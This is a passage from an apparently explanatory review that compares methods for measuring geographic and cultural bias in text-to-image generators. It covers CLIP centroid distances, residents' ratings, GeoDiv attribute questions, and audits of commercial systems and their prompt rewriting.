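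Another possible cause is the small number of images. Participants saw two default images per noun from each model, 20 in all, whereas Naik and Nushi generated 250 per situation. One strange image among 20 can change a country's average by up to 0.2 points. That could reverse the order of Germany and Mexico in the Stable Diffusion ratings, but not that of Germany and India in the DALL-E 2 ratings.

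The two studies also cover different subjects. Flags are one of Basu and colleagues' ten nouns, and a score of 5 instead of 1 for flags adds 0.4 to a country's average. If the default flags were mostly American, they would raise the American rating but not the Indian one. Naik and Nushi's averages include gyms, offices and many other subjects that Basu and colleagues left out. Comparing only the shared subjects might not remove the conflict, since weddings are one of them and Stable Diffusion's wedding distances are 0.07 for Germany and 0.27 for India.

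Germany's result probably has more to do with CLIP. Adding Germany to the prompt moved DALL-E 2's centroid less than adding any of the other five countries, but it raised residents' ratings the most, by 1.99 points. German participants evidently saw large differences that had little effect on the CLIP vectors. For example, most people who write captions may call both a wooden suburban house and a plastered one with a steep tiled roof "a house". The word "typical", which appeared only in the country-named prompts, may also have helped raise the ratings.

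For India, the more likely cause is that the distance compares the default images with the model's own images of India, and both can look familiar to an Indian. A modern flat and an old village house look very different, but India has plenty of each. The Stable Diffusion ratings, 3.03 for default images and 3.48 for images of India, fit this explanation. The participants also did paid tasks online, so they may live in more modern surroundings than most Indians. Villagers might have rated the default images lower.

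### Testing CLIP against the ratings

Basu and colleagues also examined whether CLIP could replace the participants. In their first, image-to-text test, they calculated the cosine similarity between each image and a sentence such as "high definition image of a typical house in India", then compared it with the ratings.

In the broadest comparison, residents judged images generated with their country's name in the prompt against default images. When they preferred the images from the prompt with the country's name, the CLIP scores agreed in 98.7% of cases for DALL-E 2 and 96.4% for Stable Diffusion. This was an easy test, because the researchers used that same prompt to calculate the scores.

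CLIP scores agreed poorly with residents' ratings in finer comparisons. The correlation between CLIP scores and country ratings was 0.01 for country-named images and 0.34 for default ones. If each figure covers 27 countries, the 95% interval for the second runs from about −0.05 to 0.64, so the true value could be zero. In a set of image pairs, residents found the image with the higher CLIP score more representative 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Residents also rated DALL-E 2's country-named images about 0.6 points above Stable Diffusion's, a difference that did not appear in the CLIP scores.

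The second test compared images with other images, which is closer to centroid distance. For each Stable Diffusion image, the researchers took four DALL-E 2 images of the same noun that residents of the same country had rated. They used the rating of the one with the most similar CLIP image vector as the prediction. The mean squared error was about 1.4 for default images and 1.56 for country-named ones. Guessing 3 every time gave errors of 1.18 and 0.83.

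Copying a single rating is a harsh way to test the vectors, though. Suppose the copied and actual ratings have the same mean, the same variance σ² and a correlation of r. The expected squared error from copying is

2σ²(1 − r),

while guessing the mean every time gives σ². Copying therefore wins only if r is above 0.5. For default images r was 0.46, so copying would lose slightly even though the neighbour's rating is informative. Moving each copied rating part of the way towards the mean could reduce the error to σ²(1 − r²), or 0.79σ². For country-named images r was 0.01, and no such adjustment would help.

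Even the correlation of 0.46 may have little to do with CLIP, because the neighbour always showed the same noun. If residents rate both models' beaches highly and both models' flags poorly, choosing a neighbour at random would also produce a correlation. Four other image encoders also used neighbours with the same noun, but their errors for default images were larger than CLIP's, between 1.55 and 2.04, so CLIP's vectors seem to have added something for those images. For country-named images, two of the other encoders did slightly better than CLIP.

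### Similar objects and familiar places

The ratings combine two questions, whether two images look alike and whether an image looks like a place. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, a later study by Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), separates them. They collected more than 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia, using GeoDE photographs and images from two generators. The images showed bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Several of the researchers had also worked on *DIG In*, which compared generated objects with GeoDE photographs.

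The first question was image-to-image. Annotators saw a reference image and two others, and chose the one whose object looked more like the object in the reference. For each image encoder f, the researchers calculated

‖f(reference) − f(far)‖² − ‖f(reference) − f(close)‖²,

where "close" and "far" are the nearer and more distant of the two images in the encoder's space. For vectors of length 1, this is twice the difference between the two cosine similarities. When the difference was small, annotators picked the closer image only about half the time. When it was large, they almost always did. CLIP and DINOv2 agreed with people better than Inceptionv3, the network behind FID, and DINOv2 was slightly ahead of CLIP for small differences. The pattern was the same for annotators in all three regions.

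Ranking countries by centroid distance is a similar comparison, with the default centroid as the reference. By analogy, a large gap, such as between the United States and Nigeria, is more trustworthy than a small one, such as between Germany and Brazil. But the annotators compared single objects, and their choices were influenced by colour, size, dog breed and camera angle. CLIP could agree with them on these features without capturing anything about a country.

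For the second question, annotators looked at 6,600 single images and marked the regions where that kind of object or background could be found. People from a region were more likely than outsiders to recognise real photographs taken there. Locals often accepted plain bags without regional patterns, or cars on ordinary streets. Outsiders more readily accepted stereotypes, such as very simple cooking pots for Southeast Asia and rural scenes with basic buildings for Africa. One annotator in Southeast Asia identified European backgrounds by whether the place was "classy or elegant".

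Hall and colleagues then ran an image-to-text test, scoring each image against text that named a region. Generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia could score 2 to 5 points higher than real photographs or generated images of Europe. Those images also tended to contain strong stereotypes, which seem to raise the score. CLIPScore was much better for checking whether the requested object was present, and a cosine threshold between 0.21 and 0.25 worked well for this wherever the annotators lived.

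Given these disagreements, whether human ratings support a distance may depend on who gives them. A street with no regional features may look normal to someone in Lagos and still be far from a model's stereotyped "street in Africa". Residents might disagree with that large distance even if outsiders accept it. This fits the high ratings Indians gave default images, but it doesn't explain the German ratings, because Germans also judged their own surroundings and rejected the same kind of image.

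### CLIPScore and cultural detail

Two 2025 studies, *Exposing Blindspots* on image editing and *CulturalFrames* on ordinary generation, tested CLIPScore on cultural detail. CLIPScore measures image-to-text similarity, so their main results may not apply to centroid distance, which doesn't use the text encoder.

*CulturalFrames* contains 3,637 images that four generators made from prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries. Three people from the relevant country rated each image. In 44% of cases, they gave less than full marks for how well the image fit the prompt, and about half of these cases involved something the prompt only implied. For example, annotators noted that the priest and the sacred fire were missing from an image of a Hindu wedding.

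CLIPScore correlated poorly with the ratings throughout. The best automatic score for fit with the prompt came from UnifiedReward, a model trained on human preferences, with a rank correlation of 0.31. Human raters correlated with each other at 0.38, which makes 0.31 look close to the limit. The limit is actually higher. If each rating is a true value plus independent error, and two raters correlate at 0.38, a perfect score would correlate with one rater at √0.38, or 0.62. With the average of three raters, the figure would be

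√(3 × 0.38 / (1 + 2 × 0.38)) = 0.80.

There was more room for improvement than the comparison with human agreement suggests.

In a small image-to-image comparison, the researchers also plotted the CLIP vectors of pictures from Google's Imagen 3 and marked each country's centroid. Images for Asian countries formed separate clusters, while those for other regions overlapped. The overlap fits the difficulty that annotators in Europe and South America had in finding visual clues to the country.

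This is encouraging for CLIP centroids, but the check is informal. The plotting method, t-SNE, is designed to keep neighbours together when it reduces the vectors to two dimensions, but the distances it shows between clusters can be misleading. The researchers did not calculate a correlation between centroids and ratings, and none of the clusters contained default images.

*Exposing Blindspots* gives a clearer example of CLIPScore diverging from human ratings. The researchers gave an editing model an image and an instruction to make it represent, for example, a traditional house in Korea. They repeated the instruction for five rounds, each time editing the previous result. Expert raters from the country named in the instruction saw the original beside the results of the first, third and fifth rounds, and scored each for image quality and cultural representation.

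CLIPScore stayed flat or rose slightly, while the average human score fell sharply for most combinations of model and country. Some editors added flags or changed the colours instead of correcting clothes and buildings. These changes may keep an image close to the words of the prompt while making it less believable to residents. However, the human score averages quality and culture, so part of the fall may come from images that became blurred or distorted. DreamSim, an image-to-image measure used to track how far the edits had moved an image, also failed to capture the cultural decline.

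The researchers' own measure did better. It retrieves Wikipedia text about the subject, turns it into yes-or-no questions and has a vision-language model answer them from the image. It picked the same best image as the raters 73.8% of the time and the same worst image 83.7% of the time. Random guessing among the four images would score 25%. But the raters tended to prefer the unedited image, so always choosing it as the best might also score well, and would be a fairer comparison than guessing.

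### Learned and generated comparisons

*Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025) also tests image-to-image scores, using buildings, clothes and dishes from ten countries. Annotators compared one generated image with three real photographs of an artefact and rated the similarity from 1 to 5. The researchers trained an image encoder on these ratings and called the resulting similarity score CultDiff-S.

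Training reduces the following loss over N pairs of images:

L = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> [y<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>² + (1 − y<sub>i</sub>) max(0, m − d<sub>i</sub>)²].

Here d<sub>i</sub> is the straight-line distance between the two image vectors. The label y<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a matching pair, which training pulls together, and 0 for a mismatched pair, which training pushes apart until the distance reaches m. A generated image counts as a match if its average rating is at least 3. The weight w<sub>i</sub> is the human rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

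The weights may have weakened the training. A generated image with a poor rating should be a useful example of a mismatch, but its low rating gives it a low weight. If the rescaling turns a rating of 1 into 0, the worst-rated images have no effect on the training.

On artefacts kept out of the training, CultDiff-S had a rank correlation of 0.18 with the human ratings. LPIPS, an older measure of visual difference, had a correlation of −0.14. LPIPS rises as images become less alike, so its correlation should be negative, and the CultDiff-S correlation was stronger by about 0.04. Bayramli and colleagues did not report a result for CLIP, so it is unclear whether ordinary CLIP similarity would have done better or worse. Each country had only three annotators, who divided their ratings among three generators, so many images may have had just one rating. Errors in those ratings would lower every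 correlation.

Rege and colleagues ran the test closest to centroid distance, because one of their scores compares generated images only with other generated images. For example, they scored images of "banku" by their cosine similarity to images that the same model generated for "dumpling". They hoped a high similarity would show that the model had learned what banku is. A second score measured how much closer the images moved to the dumpling images when the prompt also contained "dumpling" and "Ghana". A large move would suggest that the name alone had not been enough.

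Three workers from each country said how likely the image was to be found in their country. The table gives the rank correlations between the distances and their answers. Each range covers the image encoders SigLIP 2, AIMV2 and DINOv2.

| Score | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to real photographs of the artefact | 0.17 to 0.25 | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
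| Similarity to generated images of its category | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.18 |
| Move towards the category after adding category and country | −0.19 to −0.17 | −0.21 to −0.16 | −0.08 to 0.00 |

Even the strongest correlation, 0.27, is weak. Using real photographs helped only a little, although it raised the correlation to between 0.39 and 0.52 when the workers instead rated how similar the images were to photographs. The original question may be part of the problem, because if a model generates a bank when prompted for "banku", a Ghanaian dish, a Ghanaian can still truthfully answer that the image could be found in Ghana.

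The score in the last row is the most relevant to centroid distance because it also measures how images change when words are added to the prompt. Its correlations are negative, as expected, for the two newer generators, but close to zero for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Rege and colleagues suggest that the score depends on how well a generator has learned the links between artefacts and regions. If so, distances from early versions of Stable Diffusion, such as the one Naik and Nushi tested, may be a poor guide to residents' judgements, even if similar distances work somewhat better for newer models.

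Scores that compare images with text did no better. The similarity between an image and a prompt naming only the country correlated with human judgement at 0.07 to 0.20. Rege and colleagues also tried an image-to-text score from *Navigating Cultural Chasms* (2023), which correlated at 0.10 to 0.19. They did not test that paper's image-to-image score, which is based on OpenCLIP vectors of pictures generated from prompts in different languages.

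### The missing direct test

None of these studies validates centroid distance directly. That would require residents to rate the same default images used to calculate the distances. Basu and colleagues asked the closest question, but their 27-country ratings were of different images from Naik and Nushi's. The scores from Rege and colleagues come closest in method, but the workers who rated artefacts such as banku did not rate the images generated from the category name alone, such as "dumpling".

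A direct test would be fairly simple to run. For each subject, a researcher could generate 250 default images and 250 for each country, calculate the distances, and ask residents to rate random samples from both sets. The ratings of the default images would show whether residents find them more familiar when the distance is smaller. The ratings of the country images would show whether a large distance arises because the default images look foreign or because the country images depict the country poorly.

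Once each country's average rating was reasonably stable, adding countries would matter more than adding raters. With 12 countries, an observed correlation of 0.5 between closeness and rating has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.83; with 27 countries, the interval is about 0.15 to 0.74. The sample would also need to include countries such as Nigeria and Ethiopia, which have the largest distances and no existing ratings.

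## Measures that name what differs, and tests of commercial generators

German raters gave DALL-E 2's default images low scores, but neither their ratings nor centroid distances show whether the roofs, the gardens or the streets looked foreign. To identify what differs, a researcher can ask about one feature at a time, for example whether the bride in a wedding image wears white. If she does in 90% of the default images and 20% of the Nigerian ones, the difference is 70 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3 points for 250 images per set. People can answer such questions, and so can a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and replies in text.

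### How GeoDiv turns answers into scores

*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 160,000 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. The prompts, such as "a photo of a house in Nigeria", covered ten subjects and 16 countries, with 250 images per combination from each model.

GeoDiv has four axes. Affluence runs from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxury), and maintenance from 1 (severely damaged) to 5 (excellent condition). A Nigerian clay pot on muddy ground, for example, scored 1 for affluence and 4 for maintenance. The other two axes measure how much the main object and the background vary.

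For each subject, five language models proposed questions, such as whether a house has a flat or a sloped roof, and a sixth merged their lists. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the possible answers. It then checked whether the feature was visible in each image and, if so, chose one or more answers or "none of the above". If a question has K possible answers and p<sub>k</sub> is the share of answer k, the diversity score is

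(exp(H) − 1) / (K − 1), with H = −Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>.

exp(H), known as a Hill number, is the effective number of different answers. The score is 0 if every image gets the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. If 80% of houses stand on grass, 10% on paving and 10% on dirt, exp(H) is 1.90 and the score is 0.45. The score would be the same with 80% on dirt and 10% on each of the others, so researchers have to publish the shares too. In the study, images of India and Japan vary least in affluence and maintenance, although the models mostly draw India as poor and Japan as rich.

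Gemini's answers matched the majority of three crowd workers for 86% of 240 image-question pairs. For affluence and maintenance, residents of 14 countries rated images of their own country, and Gemini's scores had rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.69 with the residents' average ratings. The residents' ratings correlated with each other at 0.61, so by the formula used earlier for *CulturalFrames*, a perfect score would reach about 0.91. Gemini fell short of that, but its figures are much higher than those for the embedding scores that Rege and colleagues tested, although wealth is probably easier to judge from a picture than whether a dish belongs in Ghana.

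Agreement on maintenance ranged from 0.37 in Britain to 0.86 in Mexico. The researchers found no raters in Nigeria or Turkey, so residents have not checked the scores for Nigeria, one of the countries the models drew as poorest.

### Poor villages and rich suburbs

Images of India, Nigeria and Colombia had an average affluence of 2.31, compared with 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The individual answers help explain the gap. About 77% of the Nigerian car images showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of the American ones showed a paved road. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, 99% of Egyptian houses were made of stone and 88% of British houses were made of brick.

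The models also differ in how they draw the same country. The table gives the average ratings for houses in Nigeria.

| Model | Affluence | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.74 | 2.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.18 | 3.81 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 4.15 | 4.99 |

FLUX.1-dev drew large houses with porches and neat lawns for Nigeria, India, Britain and the United States. The affluence ratings suggest that the model shows a wealthy suburb for all four countries. Its centroids for these countries might therefore be close together, which could be mistaken for equal representation.

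Average diversity across all four axes fell from 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.32 for FLUX.1-dev. Real photographs from GeoDE, the collection that Hall and colleagues used, were more varied, scoring 0.60 for the main object compared with 0.44 for the generated images. But none of the GeoDE photographs used here came from India or the United States, so the comparison can't show whether the models exaggerate Indian poverty.

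More diverse images aren't always more accurate. Basu, Singh and colleagues tried to correct the images of India by adding different levels of wealth to the prompts. According to Indian annotators, this raised affluence diversity from 0.52–0.62 to 0.87–0.94, depending on the model. But a perfect score would require as many luxury homes as impoverished ones, which is unlikely to match India or any other country.

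GeoDiv also doesn't measure which country's houses a model draws by default, because every prompt names a country. A researcher could easily extend it by asking the same questions about images from prompts that name no country. The shares of each answer could then be compared with those for Nigeria or Germany, using the Jensen-Shannon measure that the study already applies to pairs of countries.

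### Traditional clothes in the kitchen and on the pitch

A person can also label the images, especially if there is only one feature to check. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, used DALL-E 3 to generate images of a couple cooking at home and a group playing soccer in a public park for each of 208 countries. The study left out a 209th country, South Sudan, because its name triggered the safety filter.

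In the cooking scene, 110 images (53%) showed someone in traditional clothes. In the soccer scene, 57 images (27%) did, and 36 (17%) showed someone playing in clothes unsuited to the game. Traditional clothes appeared in 81% of the soccer images for the Middle East and North Africa and 34% of those for sub-Saharan Africa, but in none for the United States or Canada. Because each country has only one image per scene, the regional pattern is much more reliable than the result for any single country.

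Alsudais then tested whether CLIP scores would reveal the problem. For the original cooking prompt, the average cosine between image and text was 0.315 for images with traditional clothes and 0.300 for the others (CLIPScores of 0.79 and 0.75). A developer who selected images by CLIPScore might therefore end up with more traditional clothing, although the prompt didn't specify it. In the soccer scene, the two groups had similar scores, so robes didn't lower the score there either.

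The two groups of images mostly come from different countries, so the cause is uncertain. CLIP also scored the cooking images with traditional clothes higher when the text named no country, at 0.301 versus 0.289. The name of the country can't explain that difference, but a clearer view of the food or the kitchen might. A fairer test would compare two images of the same couple that differ only in their clothes.

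The word "traditional" appeared in 88% of DALL-E 3's rewritten cooking prompts but only 4% of the soccer ones. This probably contributed to the difference between the scenes. It can't be the whole explanation, because only nine of the soccer prompts contained the word but 57 of the soccer images showed traditional clothes. Other additions to the prompts may have had the same effect. One rewritten prompt asked for players "dressed appropriately for the sport, while also reflecting their cultural context", and the resulting clothes were both traditional and impractical.

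### The default person in commercial systems

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* labels the people in images generated from prompts with no demographic details. In January 2026, it tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 on four such prompts, generating 400 images per prompt with each system. Face-analysis software classified 95.9% of the people from Gemini and 96.9% of those from GPT Image 1.5 as white.

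The systems differed much more in gender.

| Prompt, followed by "photorealistic" | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The choice of default prompt would therefore matter a great deal in a centroid study. GPT Image 1.5's default set is almost all men with "a human being" and mostly women with "someone". If "a person from Nigeria" produces a different gender mix, part of the distance between the default and Nigeria centroids will reflect gender instead of nationality.

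The racial labels are uncertain because the software may label many people with medium skin tones as white. Gemini's images for "a person" had an average skin tone of 5.1 on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), compared with 3.5 for GPT Image 1.5. The study suggests that make-up and warm lighting darkened the measured tones.

Images of objects can carry similar associations even when the prompt names no demographic group. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) compared these default images for eight objects with images whose prompts did name a group. The defaults were closest to the images for middle-aged, white and male people. As with countries, a small difference could also mean that the added word had little effect.

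Audits from the second half of 2026 cover newer systems but mostly study people and social stereotypes. The broadest, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), collected 51,300 images from 27 systems, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. Some of its prompts omit the demographic group, sex or occupation to record what each system draws by default.

*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) found that Google's Nano Banana 2 had a bias score 27.5 percentage points higher for comics than for photographs, and 17.4 points higher for photographs requested in Korean than in English. FLUX.1-dev and SDXL scored close to zero, largely because they followed the instructions poorly. A low bias score, like a small centroid distance, can therefore result from poor instruction following rather than a lack of bias.

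Unlike Nano Banana 2, GPT Image 2 rarely refused the requests from Dai and colleagues, returning no image for 0.3% of them. Refusal rates can also depend on the country named in the prompt. Urman and colleagues report that DALL-E 3 blocked 72% of political prompts about China but under 17% of those about English-speaking countries. When refusal rates differ this way, averages over the remaining images cover different subjects for different countries.

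### Several models between prompt and picture

*Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) examines both prompt rewriting and image generation in OpenAI's systems. A user's request can go to GPT-4o, which rewrites it and calls GPT Image 1 or a smaller version, or a programmer can send it directly to the image model. "The default image of GPT Image 1" can therefore mean an image made with or without GPT-4o's rewriting.

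The researchers asked each system 30 times for an image of Vienna. They recorded the landmark in the foreground of each picture and the first landmark in each rewritten prompt. When called directly, GPT Image 1 showed St. Stephen's Cathedral in 29 of 30 images (97%) and another church in the remaining one. The effective number of landmarks, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared shares, was 1.07.

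The rewritten prompts from GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 were more varied than the pictures, which suggests that the image models narrowed the choice of landmarks further. But the first landmark named in a prompt isn't necessarily the most prominent one in the picture. A prompt might mention the opera house first and still produce a picture dominated by the cathedral.

Newer models were not consistently more varied. The old DALL-E 2 was the most diverse by a simple count of landmarks, weighted towards common ones, although a third of its images had no identifiable landmark. GPT Image 1.5 came first when Liu and colleagues also adjusted for how similar the landmarks were. They defined similarity as 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of steps between two landmarks in Wikidata, an open database. The cathedral's similarity is 0.25 to another church, the Karlskirche, and 0.20 to the opera house. The adjustment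 therefore treats two churches as only slightly more alike than a church and an opera house, so a ranking that depends on it is fragile.

Urman and colleagues give examples of how rewriting changes prompts that name no place. Imagen 4 rewrote "a couple" as a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset. DALL-E 3 rewrote "a family" as an East Asian mother, a white father and three children described as Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern, all having a picnic in a park.

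They also measured how often the same few words recur in prompts for one country. For Swiss and Nordic settings, at least one of the ten most distinctive words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet", appeared in 77% to 96% of the rewritten prompts. Switzerland had the most repetitive vocabulary even though its text distance from the default was only moderate, so the word counts showed a stereotype that the distance alone would not have shown.

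### What rewriting does to a centroid distance

A product can change its default centroid without changing the image model, as the picnic family example shows. Suppose three types of family image each have a cosine of 0.6 to the others, as in the earlier wedding mixture. All the default images are of the first type. All the images in the location set are of the second type, which is the model's caricature of Nigerian families. The third type is an accurate picture of Nigerian families. The distance between the default and location centroids is 0.400.

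| Default images after rewriting | Distance to the location images |
|---|---|
| 100% first type | 0.400 |
| 80% first type, 20% caricatures | 0.272 |
| 80% first type, 20% accurate images | 0.357 |

Adding caricatures to the default set brings the centroids closer than adding accurate images does, because the location images are caricatures too. Accurate images reduce the distance only because they make the default set more varied, which shortens its centroid. They are no more similar to the location images than the first type is. In both cases, a user who asks for a Nigerian family still gets the same caricature.

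*Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) found that methods for diversifying images often put implausible people into historical or culturally specific scenes, and gave Adobe Firefly as an example. Rewriting prompts with the context in mind balanced variety and plausibility better. A centroid distance could decrease with either approach.

For these reasons, a commercial system's default output depends on the whole product, including the rewriting model, its instructions and the safety filter. A company can change any of these without releasing a new image model or telling users. Repeating an audit can help detect such changes, but small differences are hard to interpret. For the 114 countries that Alsudais tested twice, 57% of cooking images showed traditional clothes in June 2024 and 51% did in February 2025. With one image per country each time, chance could explain the difference.

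Researchers can separate the stages if they can see the rewritten prompts. Urman and colleagues could choose the rewriting model for GPT Image 1.5, so the image model's name alone doesn't fully identify the system they tested. They had planned to include xAI's system, but around March 2026 it began returning an empty field instead of the rewritten prompt. Without the rewritten prompts, an audit can show what users receive but not which stage caused it.

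### What the list of questions leaves out

Attribute measures can detect only the differences their questions cover. GeoDiv's options for stoves are gas burners, electric coils or a flat glass top. More than 93% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's Egyptian stoves matched none of these. GeoDiv groups such stoves as "others", so a clay oven, a charcoal burner and an open fire would count as one kind of stove. It excluded some wood and charcoal stoves earlier because Gemini classified the type of cooktop as not visible. The score can therefore understate variety in countries where the models draw traditional stoves.

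A centroid distance needs no such list and can detect a difference that nobody expected, so the two methods work well together. A large distance can prompt someone to look at the images and write new questions, and the answers can then show how common the difference is.

The wording of the answers also contains judgements. The top level of GeoDiv's affluence scale mentions "sleek, modern, or designer elements" and upscale brands, so an expensive house in an old local style might score lower than a new glass one. Rewording the scale hardly changed the diversity scores in a small test, but the new wording may have kept the same idea of wealth.

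Cultural questions are harder still. Basu, Singh and colleagues asked Gemini to rate how strongly each image reflected local culture, from 1 for a globally generic look to 5 for one deeply rooted in tradition. Its ratings correlated with residents' ratings at only 0.41 on average. In the countries where Gemini and residents agreed more, the real photographs scored 1.87 and Stable Diffusion 2.1's images 3.28. Ordinary bags and chairs often look much the same everywhere, so maximising this score would move generated images further from real life.

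The model that answers the questions can also share the generator's stereotypes. When Alsudais had GPT-4.1 mini rate how well the cooking images matched their prompts, it gave images with traditional clothes an average of 85 out of 100 and the others 76. CLIP also favored the images with traditional clothes. A narrow question, such as whether anyone is wearing a robe, is less open to this bias than a request for an overall rating. Urman and colleagues checked 150 of their model's image descriptions by hand and found no invented cultural details, although they call the check informal.

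Cost is a smaller obstacle. Basu, Singh and colleagues estimate that a complete assessment of one set of 250 images with Gemini costs about $68, or roughly $44,000 for the 640 sets in their study. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that researchers can run on their own hardware, gave diversity scores that correlated with Gemini's at about 0.83. The scores stabilized at 100 to 150 images per set, so researchers could use smaller sets and spend the savings on asking residents to check the answers.
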